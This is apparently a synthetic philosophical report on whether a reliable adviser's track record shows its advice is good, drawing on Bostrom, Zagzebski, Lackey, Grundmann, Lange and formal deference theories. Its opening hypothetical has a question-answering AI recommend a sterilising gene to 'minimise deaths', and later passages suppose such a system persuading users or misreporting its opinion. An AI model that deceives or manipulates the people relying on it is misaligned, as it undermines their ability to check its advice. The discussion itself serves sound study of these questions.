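# Judging advice from a source that knows far more than we do

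## The question and the terms it needs

People regularly take advice from doctors, lawyers, auditors and others who know more than they do. Usually they can follow some of the reasoning, or at least get a second opinion from another expert. This report is about cases where the gap in knowledge is too wide for either to help much. It asks what people can still use to judge the advice, and in particular whether proof that a source is reliable is enough to show that its advice is good. Philosophers first studied the problem for human experts, and it now also comes up in research on AI systems that might one day reason better than anyone.

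An online discussion of question-answering AI, a hypothetical system that only answers questions and takes no other action, includes an example in which someone asks how to reduce the number of future human deaths as much as possible. The system replies that the person should insert a gene into their DNA, and begins to spell out the sequence. We can add an assumption that isn't in the original example, that every earlier answer from this system that anyone could check was right. What does the person still not know?

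The first doubt is whether the gene does anything at all, but suppose it works exactly as promised. Unless death is cured, everyone now alive will die at some point, and so will everyone born later, so the number of future deaths is the number of people alive now plus the number of future births. Killing people today wouldn't change that sum, except by preventing births. Only fewer births would shrink it, so the best possible answer to the question, taken literally, is whatever stops births altogether. A gene that spreads and sterilises people could therefore be a correct answer. So could a gene that one participant in the discussion proposed, which would make people reproductively incompatible with *Homo sapiens*, after which no human would ever die because nobody would count as human.

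Asking follow-up questions about the plan's side effects, how it works and who else it will affect is sensible, and might well expose the sterility. But the answers come from the same system, and the person may not be able to verify them either. Another participant worried that one of the answers might include an argument so compelling that the person carries out the plan for that reason alone.

### Advisers and how to check them

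An *adviser* is the source of a recommendation, whether a person, an institution or an AI system. An adviser is someone's *epistemic superior* on a subject if it is more likely than that person to be right about it. For example, a pharmacist can be a patient's epistemic superior on drug interactions but not on tax law.

Writers on expertise often ask for more than this. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), by the philosopher Benjamin Lange, adopts Christoph Jäger's definition of "epistemic authority." An authority must really be in a much better position to know, and the layperson must correctly believe that it is able *and prepared* to help them reach the truth. The system in the gene case has shown its ability many times, but its long run of right answers doesn't establish that it is prepared to help, because systems with many different goals could give the same answers.

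Seeming superior is different from being superior. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes deference on hard questions as relying on another entity because one *perceives* it as more capable. It observes that people don't usually treat calculators, maps or clocks as authorities in this way, since those have no expertise or judgment. Relying on this perception can do harm. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning. Scrutiny presumably helped because the AI made mistakes that a layperson could catch, so the result doesn't settle what to do about an adviser whose mistakes, if any, a layperson couldn't detect.

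An adviser's *track record* is the share of its past answers to checkable questions that were right. If the system has given 1,000 such answers, all correct, its record supports an error rate below about 0.3% for questions drawn at random from the same pool, at the usual 95% confidence level (solve (1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05 for *p*). The record doesn't support that bound for the gene question, which is outside the pool. The person asked the system precisely because nobody could work out the answer.

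In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that greatly outperform humans in virtually every domain, the philosopher Nick Bostrom raises the same difficulty about testing AI agents as their designers enhance them. The designers can validate their tests only on agents with existing levels of ability, but must then use them on more capable agents. Bostrom thinks small steps and long trials would help, though they would slow the work somewhat and could still miss subtle flaws.

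There are two ways to assess advice. A *source check* uses evidence about the adviser, such as its record, methods and motives. A *content check* uses evidence about what the adviser recommends, whoever recommends it. In the gene case, a source check would cover the 1,000 earlier answers and how the developers trained the system. For a content check, a geneticist might start by comparing the sequence with known genes and testing it in cells. If she found that it shuts down sperm production, she would know enough to judge the advice, even without understanding everything about the sequence.

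Content checks get harder as the knowledge gap widens. A chess beginner watching two grandmasters can't tell the strong moves from the weak ones, though he can see who gets checkmated in the end. In the gene example, waiting to see the outcome would be unwise. The same difficulty already arises in medical imaging and high-frequency trading. Lange describes AI systems in these fields that outperform human specialists at some tasks, partly by using patterns in very large datasets that no human could reasonably discern. A radiologist may therefore have good evidence that a system reads scans well but be unable to work out why it flagged a particular scan.

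### Advice, testimony and command

Grammatically, "insert this gene" is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false. But the system's record consists entirely of answers that were right or wrong. To see how far such a record can support the system's advice, it helps to distinguish advice from two related concepts.

*Testimony* presents a claim as true, such as "this sequence lowers fertility" or "the bridge is closed". A *command* directs someone to act and relies on the speaker's authority to give orders. When a sergeant orders a private to dig a trench, the order itself gives the private a reason to dig, even if the trench is pointless. *Advice* also concerns what to do, but it leaves the decision to the person advised, and the adviser's rank creates no duty to obey. Good advice is good because of reasons that would hold even if nobody had voiced them.

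Still, advice contains testimony. Anyone who sincerely recommends the gene implies that inserting it will reduce future deaths and that a reduction achieved in this way is worth having. A thousand right answers about chemistry and demography are evidence for the claim about deaths, but they are evidence for the claim about worth only if some of them were also about the relative value of things and someone had a way to check those answers.

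Leaving the decision with a human can also become a formality if the person can't assess the advice and follows it anyway. In practice, the advice then works almost like a command. Some people in the discussion of the gene case hoped that a system that only answered questions would be safe, because it wouldn't act on the world. Others objected that anyone who built such a system would build it to act on its answers.

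### Three standards for good advice

"Is this good advice?" can mean at least three things, namely whether the claims behind the advice are true, whether the recommended act is morally right, and whether following the advice would be good for the person who receives it. These are the standards of truth, morality and helpfulness. (What counts as helpful depends on one's theory of a person's good, such as pleasure or getting what one wants.) Advice can meet one standard and fail another, but most everyday advice meets all three or fails all three, which is probably why people rarely separate them.

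The advice to use the gene that sterilises everyone is true but harmful. Future deaths fall as the system predicted, and humanity dies out because no more children are born.

Advice can be false but useful. Suppose a doctor tells a forgetful patient that his pills work only if he takes them at eight in the evening, when in fact any hour would do. The patient believes her, never misses a dose, and recovers. The advice did him good, though one might think the doctor wronged him by lying.

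Advice can also be morally right but bad for the person advised. A friend urges an engineer to report that her employer has falsified brake test results. The friend has the facts right, and the engineer ought to report the fraud. She does, loses her job, and never works in the industry again.

A track record is much more useful for judging a source by some of these standards than by others. People can often check the answer to a factual question. They can also check helpfulness, though less precisely. A person who moved to another city on a friend's advice can ask herself a year later whether the move did her good, although she may misjudge it. Moral questions have no agreed set of correct answers, so a record of checked answers will include few or none of them.

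### What "independently of competence" could mean

Judging advice independently of the adviser's competence can mean two things. On a strong reading, the adviser's record is irrelevant to the quality of the advice. On a weak reading, the record is relevant but not sufficient, so even if it is perfect, we must establish something more before we count the advice as good.

The strong reading fails as a rule for judging advice, because the person who has to decide can't see the quality of the advice directly. She has to work from evidence, and the source's record is evidence. Suppose a patient has two incompatible treatment plans and can't assess either. One comes from an oncologist with twenty years of good results, the other from a stranger at a bus stop. If she ignores their records, she might as well toss a coin. The strong reading is appealing because it resembles a true claim, that a source's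 record doesn't make its advice good. Good advice from a fool is still good advice, and whether the gene is dangerous depends on biology, however often the source has been right before.

The weak reading survives this example, and Lange gives it support from within the theory of knowledge, with no appeal to morality. He proposes that users defer by default to an AI system with an established advantage in its domain, and that they withhold or revisit that deference on any of four grounds:

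- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

At least two of these apply to the gene. The system's record covers checkable questions, and a recommendation to alter the human genome goes well beyond those. The person also knows that when they asked about deaths, they had no wish to end human reproduction, which the system may not have considered.

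Now imagine that neither worry applies, nor do the other two. Lange's rule then tells the user to defer, but his rule is about whether to *believe* a proposition. The user may believe that the gene would minimise future deaths and still have no answer to whether anyone should insert it. (There is a further dispute about belief itself, over whether a reliable authority's judgment should replace a layperson's own reasons or merely join them. The replacement view goes by the name of preemption, and the weak reading is compatible with it, since one can let an authority settle the facts without letting it settle the act.)

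### Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference

The best-known argument for relying heavily on a superior adviser comes from chapter 13 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He asks which final goal people should give a superintelligence, supposing they knew how to give it any goal they liked. He doubts that they could choose well, because they might be wrong about morality, about what is good for them, and even about what they want. He notes that no ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. In the survey he cites, the most popular option was deontology (roughly, the view that some acts are right or wrong whatever their consequences), with 25.9% support. He adds that earlier ages held moral beliefs that now look appalling, such as the acceptance of slavery, and that our own beliefs very likely contain grave errors too.

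Bostrom proposes that people describe in abstract terms what a good standard has to satisfy, and that the superintelligence work out which concrete standard satisfies it. He generalises this into what he calls the *principle of epistemic deference*. He argues that a future superintelligence's beliefs would probably, on most topics, be more likely than ours to be true, so we should "defer to the superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible".

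His argument requires only that the superintelligence be right more often than we are, not that it be infallible, so it is hard to resist the principle by replying that any adviser can err. A person who overrules a better judge whenever the two disagree will, on the whole, swap true beliefs for false ones.

Bostrom offers the principle as a heuristic, and in an endnote he adds that we should not defer on topics where we have good reason to think our own beliefs are more accurate. His example is that a person may know what they are thinking at a given moment better than a superintelligence that can't scan brains. But he then largely withdraws the exception, writing that if the superintelligence has access to our opinions, we could also leave it to judge *when* our opinions deserve trust. That seems fine if we already know the adviser is accurate and honest. It would be a mistake with the system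 in the gene case, because the person would be relying on the system to decide whether their doubts about it should count.

The phrase "whenever feasible" also hides a practical problem. The principle concerns the superintelligence's *opinion*, but a person gets only its output. The output matches the opinion only if the system reports what it believes, which superior knowledge doesn't guarantee. Someone could fully accept Bostrom's principle and still refuse the gene because they can't tell whether the recommendation expresses the system's opinion about what they ought to do.

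Bostrom still gives human judgment about values some weight in the meantime. In the same chapter, he discusses a proposal to have an AI carry out what humanity would wish for if people knew more and thought faster, and he considers the objection that nobody could find out what that is. He replies that people can already make informed guesses. For example, it is more plausible that humanity would wish for future people to live rich and happy lives than for everyone to sit on stools in a dark room in pain. Bostrom is arguing that a superintelligence could make such judgments too, but his argument assumes that we can make some of them ourselves. Anyone who accepts that assumption has at least the beginnings of a content check on values, even when an adviser reasons far better than they do.

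## Whether an adviser's record should replace our own reasons

Suppose the system's answer in the gene case is a purely factual claim that the sequence it recommends lowers fertility. A biology student who has read a few papers on the subject thinks it does not. Judging by their records, the system is more likely to be right. The student could set her own reasons aside and believe the system's answer, as preemption requires. Or she could treat the answer as one very strong reason and weigh it with everything else she knows, which is the *total evidence view*. She will usually end up with the same belief either way, but the two policies can lead to different beliefs when her reasons for disagreeing are strong, or seem strong to her.

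### From political authority to belief

The philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption to explain political authority, and Linda Zagzebski adapted it to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her account, a layperson who learns that an authority believes something gains a reason to believe it too, and this reason replaces the layperson's other reasons on the matter.

Moving from law to belief requires a separate argument. An order can create a reason to act, but believing a claim about a gene doesn't make it true. For an authority's belief to replace a layperson's own reasons, she must benefit from the replacement, and the obvious benefit is having more true beliefs.

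Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), rejects the view, but she quotes the two conditions under which Zagzebski thinks a person may treat someone as an authority. Either is enough. The person must conscientiously judge that, if she believes what the authority believes and doesn't try to work the matter out herself, she is

- more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one, or
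- more likely to form a belief that will survive her own conscientious self-reflection.

"Conscientiously" means using one's faculties as well as one can to reach the truth. A track record bears directly on the condition about truth, but a person can meet the condition about self-reflection without one if the authority's beliefs fit well with that person's other beliefs. Lackey emphasizes this point, as we will see.

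The word "replace" is a little misleading. Lackey explains that Zagzebski means something milder than throwing out our own reasons. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it may also be in a hurry and afraid of an expensive ticket. She still has those reasons and knows that she has them, but she doesn't weigh them against the law. In the jargon, the law *screens off* her other reasons. She can still use them for other purposes, so her hurry might lead her to phone ahead. Similarly, the biology student would remember her papers but stop using them to decide whether the sequence lowers fertility.

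### The track record argument

Raz's main argument for preemption concerns accuracy. He imagines a range of cases in which an authority makes fewer mistakes than a layperson who has no other relevant information. She is reluctant to defer completely, so she makes up her own mind first and then adds some weight to the authority's side wherever they disagree. When the extra weight changes her mind, she gives the authority's answer, and her error rate in those cases falls to the authority's. When it doesn't, she keeps her own answer and continues to make more mistakes than the authority does. She can therefore match the authority's accuracy only by deferring completely.

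Suppose an adviser answers 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly and a layperson answers 60% correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that whether one is right doesn't affect how likely the other is to be right.

| | Layperson right | Layperson wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 540 | 360 |
| Adviser wrong | 60 | 40 |

Suppose an adviser gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, a layperson gets 600 right, and their errors are independent. If each question has only two possible answers, they agree on 580 questions, and the shared answer is right on 540 of those, or 93%. They disagree on the other 420, and the adviser is right on 360 of those, or 86%. The layperson gets 900 right if she always defers and 600 if she never does. If she holds out in a third of the disagreements, but is no better than chance at picking the ones where she is right, she gets 20 of those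 140 questions right where the adviser would have got 120, and her total is 800.

These numbers are worse for the layperson than Raz's wording suggests. He writes that where she still contradicts the authority, her rate of mistakes stays the same. But her 40% error rate is an average over all the questions. On those where a 90% adviser disagrees with her, she is wrong 86% of the time. If the two tended to make the same mistakes, the numbers in the table would change, but the questions only the adviser gets right would still outnumber those only the layperson gets right by 300, because the adviser gets 300 more right in total.

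Zagzebski also cites experiments in which rats do better than people. A green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light the rest, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to predict green about 75% of the time. A person who guesses at random in those proportions is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), because she sometimes guesses red but can't predict when it will flash.

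Lackey replies that the argument shows at most that one should always follow the authority, which one can do without setting any reasons aside. The layperson could count all her own reasons and still give the authority's answer enough weight to outweigh them every time. Thomas Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities* (2021), objects that she can't pick whatever weight gives the desired result. The weight has to match how trustworthy the authority is, and then it won't always outweigh her own reasons. In his example, the authority is 55% confident in a claim and the layperson is 10% confident. She considers the authority twice as trustworthy as herself, so she gives its opinion a weight of two-thirds and her own a weight of one-third. The weighted average is 40%, so she concludes that the claim is probably false, although the better judge thinks it is probably true.

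This is a good objection to averaging, but there are other ways to weigh evidence. In the worked example, the adviser's "yes" favours yes by 9 to 1, since the adviser is right nine times for every time it is wrong. The layperson's "no" favours no by only 3 to 2. If neither answer was more likely to begin with, the ordinary rules of probability combine these into odds of 6 to 1 for yes, which is the 86% from before. So she can give each opinion the weight its record supports and still side with the adviser every time. Lackey seems to be right on this point. The track record argument supports following a better judge when there is nothing else to go on, but it doesn't show that one must stop weighing evidence.

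Preemption has another advantage when the layperson's weighing is unreliable. Lackey gives the example of someone who knows she is bad at recognising sexist remarks and has a colleague who is excellent at it. If she weighs the colleague's word against her own impressions, the prejudices behind those impressions may also affect the weighing. She would probably do better to take the colleague's word.

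### When it pays to override a better judge

Lackey also denies that people should always follow the authority. She thinks they would do better to follow it except when they are certain or know that it is wrong, or when its claim is highly doubtful.

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 questions in the worked example, or 2%, are about something the layperson knows extremely well, such as the layout of her own street. She gets 99.9% of these right, and the adviser still gets 90%. When they disagree about one of them, she is right about 99% of the time. If she overrides the adviser on these 20 questions and defers on the rest, she gets practically all 20 right where the adviser would have got 18, and her total rises from 900 to about 902. The gain is small, but it shows that deferring on every question isn't always the best policy. The adviser's 90% is an average over the whole set, so we can't tell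 from it alone who is more likely to be right about a particular question.

But the layperson has to recognise these questions when she meets them. Grundmann doubts that people can, and cites the psychologist David Dunning. According to Dunning, people feel confident in a judgment when they can give explicit reasons for it, when it comes to them easily, and when it fits what they already believe. None of these is a good sign that the judgment is true if the person doesn't know the subject.

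Suppose she overrides the adviser whenever she feels certain, but some of those questions are ordinary ones on which she is right only 60% of the time. She gains 9.9 percentage points of accuracy over the adviser on each question she really knows, and loses 30 on each one she only thinks she knows. So overriding the adviser makes her more accurate overall only if she really knows the answer to more than three-quarters of the questions she feels certain about.

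Grundmann's example of how badly this can go is the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, behind one of which there is a car. The host opens one of the other two, shows that the car isn't there, and offers her the chance to switch to the remaining door. In the studies Grundmann cites, about 85% of people don't switch, because the two closed doors seem equally good. In fact switching wins two times out of three, as mathematicians have proved and simulated. Most people who overrule the mathematicians here would feel sure of themselves. (Advice that seems plainly false raises further problems, which come up later.)

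A layperson's being good at something is no longer a reason to override the adviser if it is better than she is at everything. Suppose the adviser is right 99.99% of the time on every kind of question, rather than 90%. Even when they disagree about the layout of her own street, it is right in about 10 of every 11 cases, so she should give way.

She may still have evidence that the adviser lacks. Grundmann points out in *Preemptive Authority* that an astrophysicist can predict a comet's return much more accurately than a layperson can, but is no better at seeing whether it has appeared in the night sky. Similarly, a person sitting next to a window may be better able to tell whether it is open than a system with no camera in the room. Bostrom's example of a person's present thoughts is another such case. But she can often tell the adviser what she sees, and once the adviser has taken that into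 account, she no longer has this reason to override it.

An adviser that is right 99.9% of the time could still be wrong about every question of one kind, if that kind makes up a thousandth of the total. A random set of 1,000 questions would have a better than one-in-three chance of containing none of that kind, so the system in the gene case could have a weak spot like this and still have a perfect record. Someone who knew where the weak spot was should override the system there, but someone who knows only that there might be one has a reason to be less confident and no way to tell which answers to reject.

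### The argument from undercutting defeat

The track record argument is about long-run accuracy and leaves unclear why a perfectly good reason should become unusable once an expert has spoken. Lackey presses this point, since evidence normally adds up and preemption seems to require some of it to stop counting. Grundmann considers this her most important objection and thinks Zagzebski has no answer to it. He and Jan Constantin have developed a different argument meant to answer it.

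The argument relies on a standard distinction between two ways new information can undermine a belief. A *rebutting defeater* is evidence that the belief is false. An *undercutting defeater* is evidence that one's grounds don't support the belief. Suppose a factory worker sees widgets that look red and believes that they are red. If a colleague tells him that they are white, she gives him a rebutting defeater, and if she tells him that a red lamp is shining on them, she gives him an undercutting one. In the second case the widgets may still be red, but he can no longer tell by looking.

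Grundmann thinks that undercutting can disable even a perfect proof. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem correctly, and then a trustworthy source tells her that she has unknowingly breathed a gas that makes invalid proofs seem valid. Her proof still entails the theorem, and no extra evidence could change that. Yet it seems irrational for her to keep relying on it. If so, evidence can stop counting even when nothing outweighs it, and preemption would be another example of an effect people already accept.

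According to Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption Through Undercutting Defeat*, an authority's belief has the same effect. It gives a layperson a reason to adopt the belief, and also a reason to think that it results from a better evaluation of her own evidence. Grundmann's later restatement goes roughly as follows, from the layperson's point of view:

1. I have good reason to believe that the authority's judgment on this question, which lies within its field, is most likely rational.
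2. I have good reason to believe that the authority has most likely considered all the evidence from that field that I have.
3. So I have good reason to believe that a judgment that departs from the authority's would most likely be irrational.
4. If I use my own evidence from the field, I will either reach the authority's judgment or depart from it.
5. If I reach the same judgment, my evidence has made no difference.
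6. If I depart from it, I have good reason to believe that using my evidence was irrational, and this makes it irrational for me to use it.
7. So I can't rationally use my own evidence from the field.

His example is Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic. Someone asks him for 175,998 plus 22,453, and within seconds he answers 198,451. If a bystander does the sum in her head and gets something else, she has most likely made a mistake, so her result gives her no reason to doubt his.

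The argument works only under three conditions: the question lies within the authority's field, the layperson has no relevant evidence that the authority hasn't considered, and the evidence doesn't support a second, equally rational answer. All three hold in Bryan's case, since there is one correct sum and everybody has the same two numbers, but any of the three can fail with other advisers.

Grundmann explains that an authority meets the condition about evidence if it has considered the kinds of evidence that laypeople tend to have, even if it doesn't know every detail of what each of them has read. But he concludes that experts shouldn't let the judgment of better experts replace their own reasons. Scientists are always looking for new evidence, so a junior researcher can't assume that her seniors have seen all of hers. By the same reasoning, a doctor who has examined a patient needn't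 drop her own reasons in favour of an AI system that was given only the scan.

The condition about fields still lets laypeople use reasons from outside the field, such as the authority's qualifications, signs of bribery, an obvious fallacy, or the views of other experts. Grundmann discusses the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg, who denies that a virus causes AIDS. Duesberg influenced the government of South Africa, which then failed to provide antiretroviral drugs, and hundreds of thousands of people died preventable deaths. Most laypeople couldn't have refuted him on virology, but they could have found out that his colleagues had considered his arguments carefully and that none of them accepted his view.

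*Uniqueness* is the assumption that a body of evidence supports only one rational answer. Grundmann thinks laypeople can assume it by default, but he doesn't claim that it always holds. It seems reasonable when the question is whether a sequence lowers fertility, but much less obvious when the question is whether fewer deaths would be worth the loss of future generations. If informed people can rationally disagree about the second question, someone who disagrees with an authority's answer to it isn't irrational just for disagreeing, and the argument fails at its third step.

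The sixth step is also controversial because it assumes that good evidence that one is being irrational is enough to make one irrational, even if one's original reasoning was flawless. Some philosophers deny this and think the mathematician may keep believing her theorem despite the gas. Grundmann relies on the assumption but acknowledges that it needs more defence than he gives it.

The fifth step is doubtful too, because agreement makes a difference. In the worked example, the adviser's answer is 93% likely to be right when the layperson independently agrees with it and 86% likely when she doesn't. She should accept the answer in both cases, but someone who will risk an operation only if the diagnosis is at least 90% certain should go ahead only in the first. Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), also thinks that preemption gives its worst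 results when the layperson and the authority already agree. A preemptionist could answer that "I got 198,451 too" is evidence that Bryan didn't slip, and that using it this way differs from relying on one's own calculation. That may be right, but the layperson's own thinking still affects how confident she should be, and therefore what she should do.

### Insular communities and the expert as adviser

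Lackey's best-known objection concerns people who trust the wrong authorities. Someone raised among white supremacists might ask herself, as conscientiously as she can, whether her beliefs will hold up better if she follows the community's teachers than if she thinks for herself. She would conclude that they will, because the beliefs she uses to test the teachings come from the same teachers. She would then meet Zagzebski's condition about self-reflection, so it would be rational for her to believe what they teach. Members of more insular communities would pass this test more easily.

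One could drop that condition and instead require good evidence that the authority is reliable, as Grundmann's definition of an authority does. But he concedes that preemption doesn't reliably protect people in a deceptive environment. In the Soviet Union under Stalin, official biology rejected genetics, and a layperson who followed the majority of experts would have been badly misled. Grundmann replies that she would probably have been misled anyway, because someone with no training was unlikely to see that the official doctrine was a fraud by thinking about genetics on her own. Soviet biologists could see it, but his rule doesn't bind experts. He claims only that preemption does better than the alternatives in general.

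The total evidence view also has trouble with cults. Lackey argues that her account doesn't automatically make a cult member's beliefs rational, because beliefs are only as rational as the evidence behind them. But a cult can also control what evidence its members see, so a member who carefully weighs all of it may still believe the doctrine. The advantage of the total evidence view is that it lets her use contrary evidence if any reaches her.

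Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers rather than authorities, so that their testimony is always evidence to weigh with the rest. Her model is the expert witness. Jurors don't have to adopt an expert's opinion, and there would be little point in having jurors if they did. The two sides often call experts who disagree, and the jury considers everything it has heard.

On this model an expert should be right and also be able to explain her view, listen to people's concerns and answer their questions. Lackey illustrates this with Matilda, an oncologist who was off work when a patient's test results came in. A competent colleague mentions to her that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer but gives no details, and Matilda tells the patient. She knows the diagnosis is true, but Lackey thinks she is in no position to assert it as his doctor, because she couldn't answer any questions about it.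 A doctor who passes on the verdict of an opaque AI system is in much the same position.

Lackey thinks this also makes experts easier to identify. A layperson who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can still tell which one explains things better. This is true, but it helps only if good explainers also tend to be right. Lackey agrees that someone who is wholly unreliable is no expert, however well she presents her case, so the layperson still needs a way to judge reliability. When an adviser reasons far better than its audience, a convincing explanation may be evidence only of its skill at persuasion.

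### Deference to AI systems

Lange applies the dispute to AI. He calls preemption in favour of a recognised artificial authority *AI preemptionism*. He sees its appeal, since AI systems can be very accurate and don't get tired. But he thinks the usual objections to preemption become more serious when the authority is a machine.

He worries that a system's success makes it look infallible, so users assume it already accounts for their reasons. He also worries that AI systems can shape what people see and read, which makes a corrupt environment harder to notice than a human cult. Many systems, he adds, give a verdict without reasons. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with such a verdict gives up her grounds for a diagnosis and gets no others.

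Preemptionists can accept much of this. If a user has no good reason to think that a system considered her evidence, the second step of the undercutting argument fails, and she may use that evidence. The worry about apparent infallibility is therefore a reason not to preempt too readily. Losing her reasons does harm the doctor's understanding, but she might still make more correct diagnoses.

Lange's own proposal is a total evidence view, but in practice it looks a lot like preemption with exceptions. Under the rule described earlier, users defer by default unless one of four exceptions applies. Grundmann would allow a layperson to hold back on very similar grounds. If no exception applies, both philosophers think a user should defer even if the system's answer seems implausible.

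They differ more over what to do with new evidence. Lange suggests that the user either give it to the system and ask for an updated assessment, or weigh it against the system's conclusion herself. For an adviser that is far better at weighing evidence, asking again seems the better choice, provided that the user can trust it to report its assessment honestly. (A later section deals with that question.)

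Lange also argues that his account keeps human experts in practice, because they have to stay alert for reasons not to defer. Grundmann also worries that if laypeople always followed experts and never learned to reason about a subject, no new experts would replace the old ones. But he thinks people can practise without relying on the results. An amateur mathematician can believe a theorem because an expert has proved it, then try to prove it himself and compare his attempt with the expert's proof. A radiologist could likewise write down her own reading of a scan before she looks at the system's, and still act on the system's.

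Lange thought in 2025 that few existing systems would easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to notice when they shouldn't defer. He thought some narrow medical imaging systems came close, if they had gone through rigorous clinical testing and doctors had a way to question odd results.

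Preemptionists have softened their view, and critics have objected to the softened versions too. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* objects that some of them can't explain how a layperson and an authority could rationally go on disagreeing. In *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, Grundmann (2026) develops a theory of rationality meant to take expert authority seriously while letting laypeople rationally scrutinize it.

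Much of that scrutiny depends on some questions being outside the expert's field. In his earlier work, Grundmann lets laypeople keep their reasons from other fields because they have no reason to expect the authority to be better there. This makes sense for a cardiologist, who may be no better than her patients at spotting a bribe. But a superintelligence would also be better than people at assessing qualifications, arguments and motives. By the same reasoning, its users should let its judgment replace theirs even about whether it is trustworthy. Yet this reasoning applies only if they already have good reason to think that its judgment is rational and that it has considered their evidence. The system's own assurance can't give them that reason, so they have to decide this with reasons of their own, even if the system would be better at weighing them.

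## How far to trust an adviser, stated in probabilities

The adviser in the earlier worked example only answered yes or no. Many advisers give probabilities instead, and a listener then has to decide how far to move her own probability towards the adviser's. Philosophers have tried to state exactly what deferring to such an adviser involves. According to the most successful answer so far, a listener defers to an adviser if she would let the adviser make her decisions.

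A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). A *conditional* credence is a degree of confidence in one claim on the supposition that another is true. It is the probability that both claims are true, as a share of the probability that the supposition is true. Someone who gives 30% to "cloud and rain" and 10% to "cloud without rain" gives 40% to cloud overall, so their credence in rain, given cloud, is 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

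### Copying the expert's number

The simplest rule is to copy. On learning that the expert's credence in a claim is *t*, the listener adopts *t* as her own:

credence(*A*, given that the expert's credence in *A* is *t*) = *t*

Philosophers call rules of this form *Reflection* principles. Bas van Fraassen proposed the original for a person's own future opinions. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) states that my current credence in a claim, on the supposition that my credence in it will be *a* at some later time, should also be *a*. Others have applied the idea to different experts. *Deference Done Right* lists highly rational agents and objective chances among those we might want to defer to.

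Reflection breaks down when an expert is unsure of its own reliability. Suppose a patient wants to adopt the opinions of whichever of two doctors is the better diagnostician, but nobody, including the doctors, is sure which one that is. Dr Ahmed thinks it is 70% likely to be her. If the patient supposes that she is the better doctor, Reflection requires him to adopt all her opinions, including her 70% confidence that she is the better doctor. But he also has to be 100% confident of this, because he is supposing it.

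Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call an expert like Ahmed *modest*. They point out that nobody who thinks the expert might be modest can satisfy Reflection, although people clearly can defer to experts who doubt themselves. A much more knowledgeable adviser might well doubt itself too, and we wouldn't want a definition of deference to exclude it for that reason.

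The usual repair is *New Reflection*. Conditional on the expert having certain opinions, the listener should adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that it was the expert. Suppose Dr Ahmed is 70% confident that she is the better doctor and 30% confident that her colleague Dr Brown is. She thinks a tumour is 90% likely to be malignant if she is the better doctor, and 20% likely if Brown is. Her overall credence is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. A patient who learned that Ahmed was the better doctor would know something she doesn't, so 90% would be a more sensible credence for him than 69%.

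This seems right, but it barely limits what the listener can think of the expert's actual opinions. Suppose instead that the better doctor, whichever one it is, thinks it 80% likely that the other doctor is better. The patient is 50-50. If he asks the better doctor which of them is better, she will always name the wrong one. Yet he satisfies New Reflection, because if either doctor learned that she was the better one, she would become certain of it, and so would he if he learned the same thing. He therefore counts as deferring to someone he knows to be wrong, whom Dorst and colleagues call an *anti-expert*.

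The trouble shows up when the patient has to bet £1 at even odds on which doctor is better. He expects to break even if he picks for himself, but he is certain to lose if he lets the better doctor pick.

### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues propose that someone defers to an expert when, for any decision, she would be at least as willing to have it made using the expert's probabilities as using her own. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney. She must decide whether to delegate before she knows what the expert thinks, based on the outcomes she expects.

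This is hard to check directly, since there are endlessly many possible decisions. So they look for an equivalent condition on the listener's opinions, and find one that they call *total trust*. It concerns estimates of quantities, where an estimate is the average of the values that a quantity might have, weighted by their probabilities. A listener totally trusts an expert if, for every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

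her estimate of *X*, given that the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*, is at least *t*.

If someone learns only that the expert expects at least 10 millimetres of rain, she should expect at least 10 millimetres too. Likewise, if she learns only that the expert expects at most 10 millimetres, she should expect no more than that. She needn't match the expert's exact figure.

A threshold avoids the problem with modest experts. The expert may not know that her own estimate is high, but learning this should raise it further, so it stays above the threshold. In the original example, suppose that if Brown is the better doctor, she gives 40% to Ahmed's being better. If the patient learns that the better doctor gives at least 70% to Ahmed, he can work out that the better doctor is Ahmed. His own credence that Ahmed is better then rises to 100%, which is above 70% as required. In the anti-expert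 case, if he learns that the better doctor gives at least 80% to Ahmed, he can work out that the better doctor is Brown, so his credence that Ahmed is better falls to zero and total trust fails.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves a result of much the same shape about a reasoner and its later self, which has had more time to think. Given that the later self will put a claim's probability above *p*, the earlier self's credence is at least about *p*. (The theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold, because the earlier self has only limited access to the later one's exact opinions.)

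The main theorem in *Deference Done Better* is that a listener totally trusts an expert if and only if she would let the expert's probabilities settle every decision. Half of the proof is short. Suppose total trust fails for some gamble, and the listener expects it to be worth only £90 when the expert values it at £100 or more. If the choice is between the gamble and a fixed £99 (or a sum closer to £100, if the expert's estimate could fall between £99 and £100), the expert takes the gamble exactly when the estimate is £100 or more. In those cases the listener expects to get £90 instead of £99. She expects to do better by taking the £99 every time, so she doesn't want the expert to decide.

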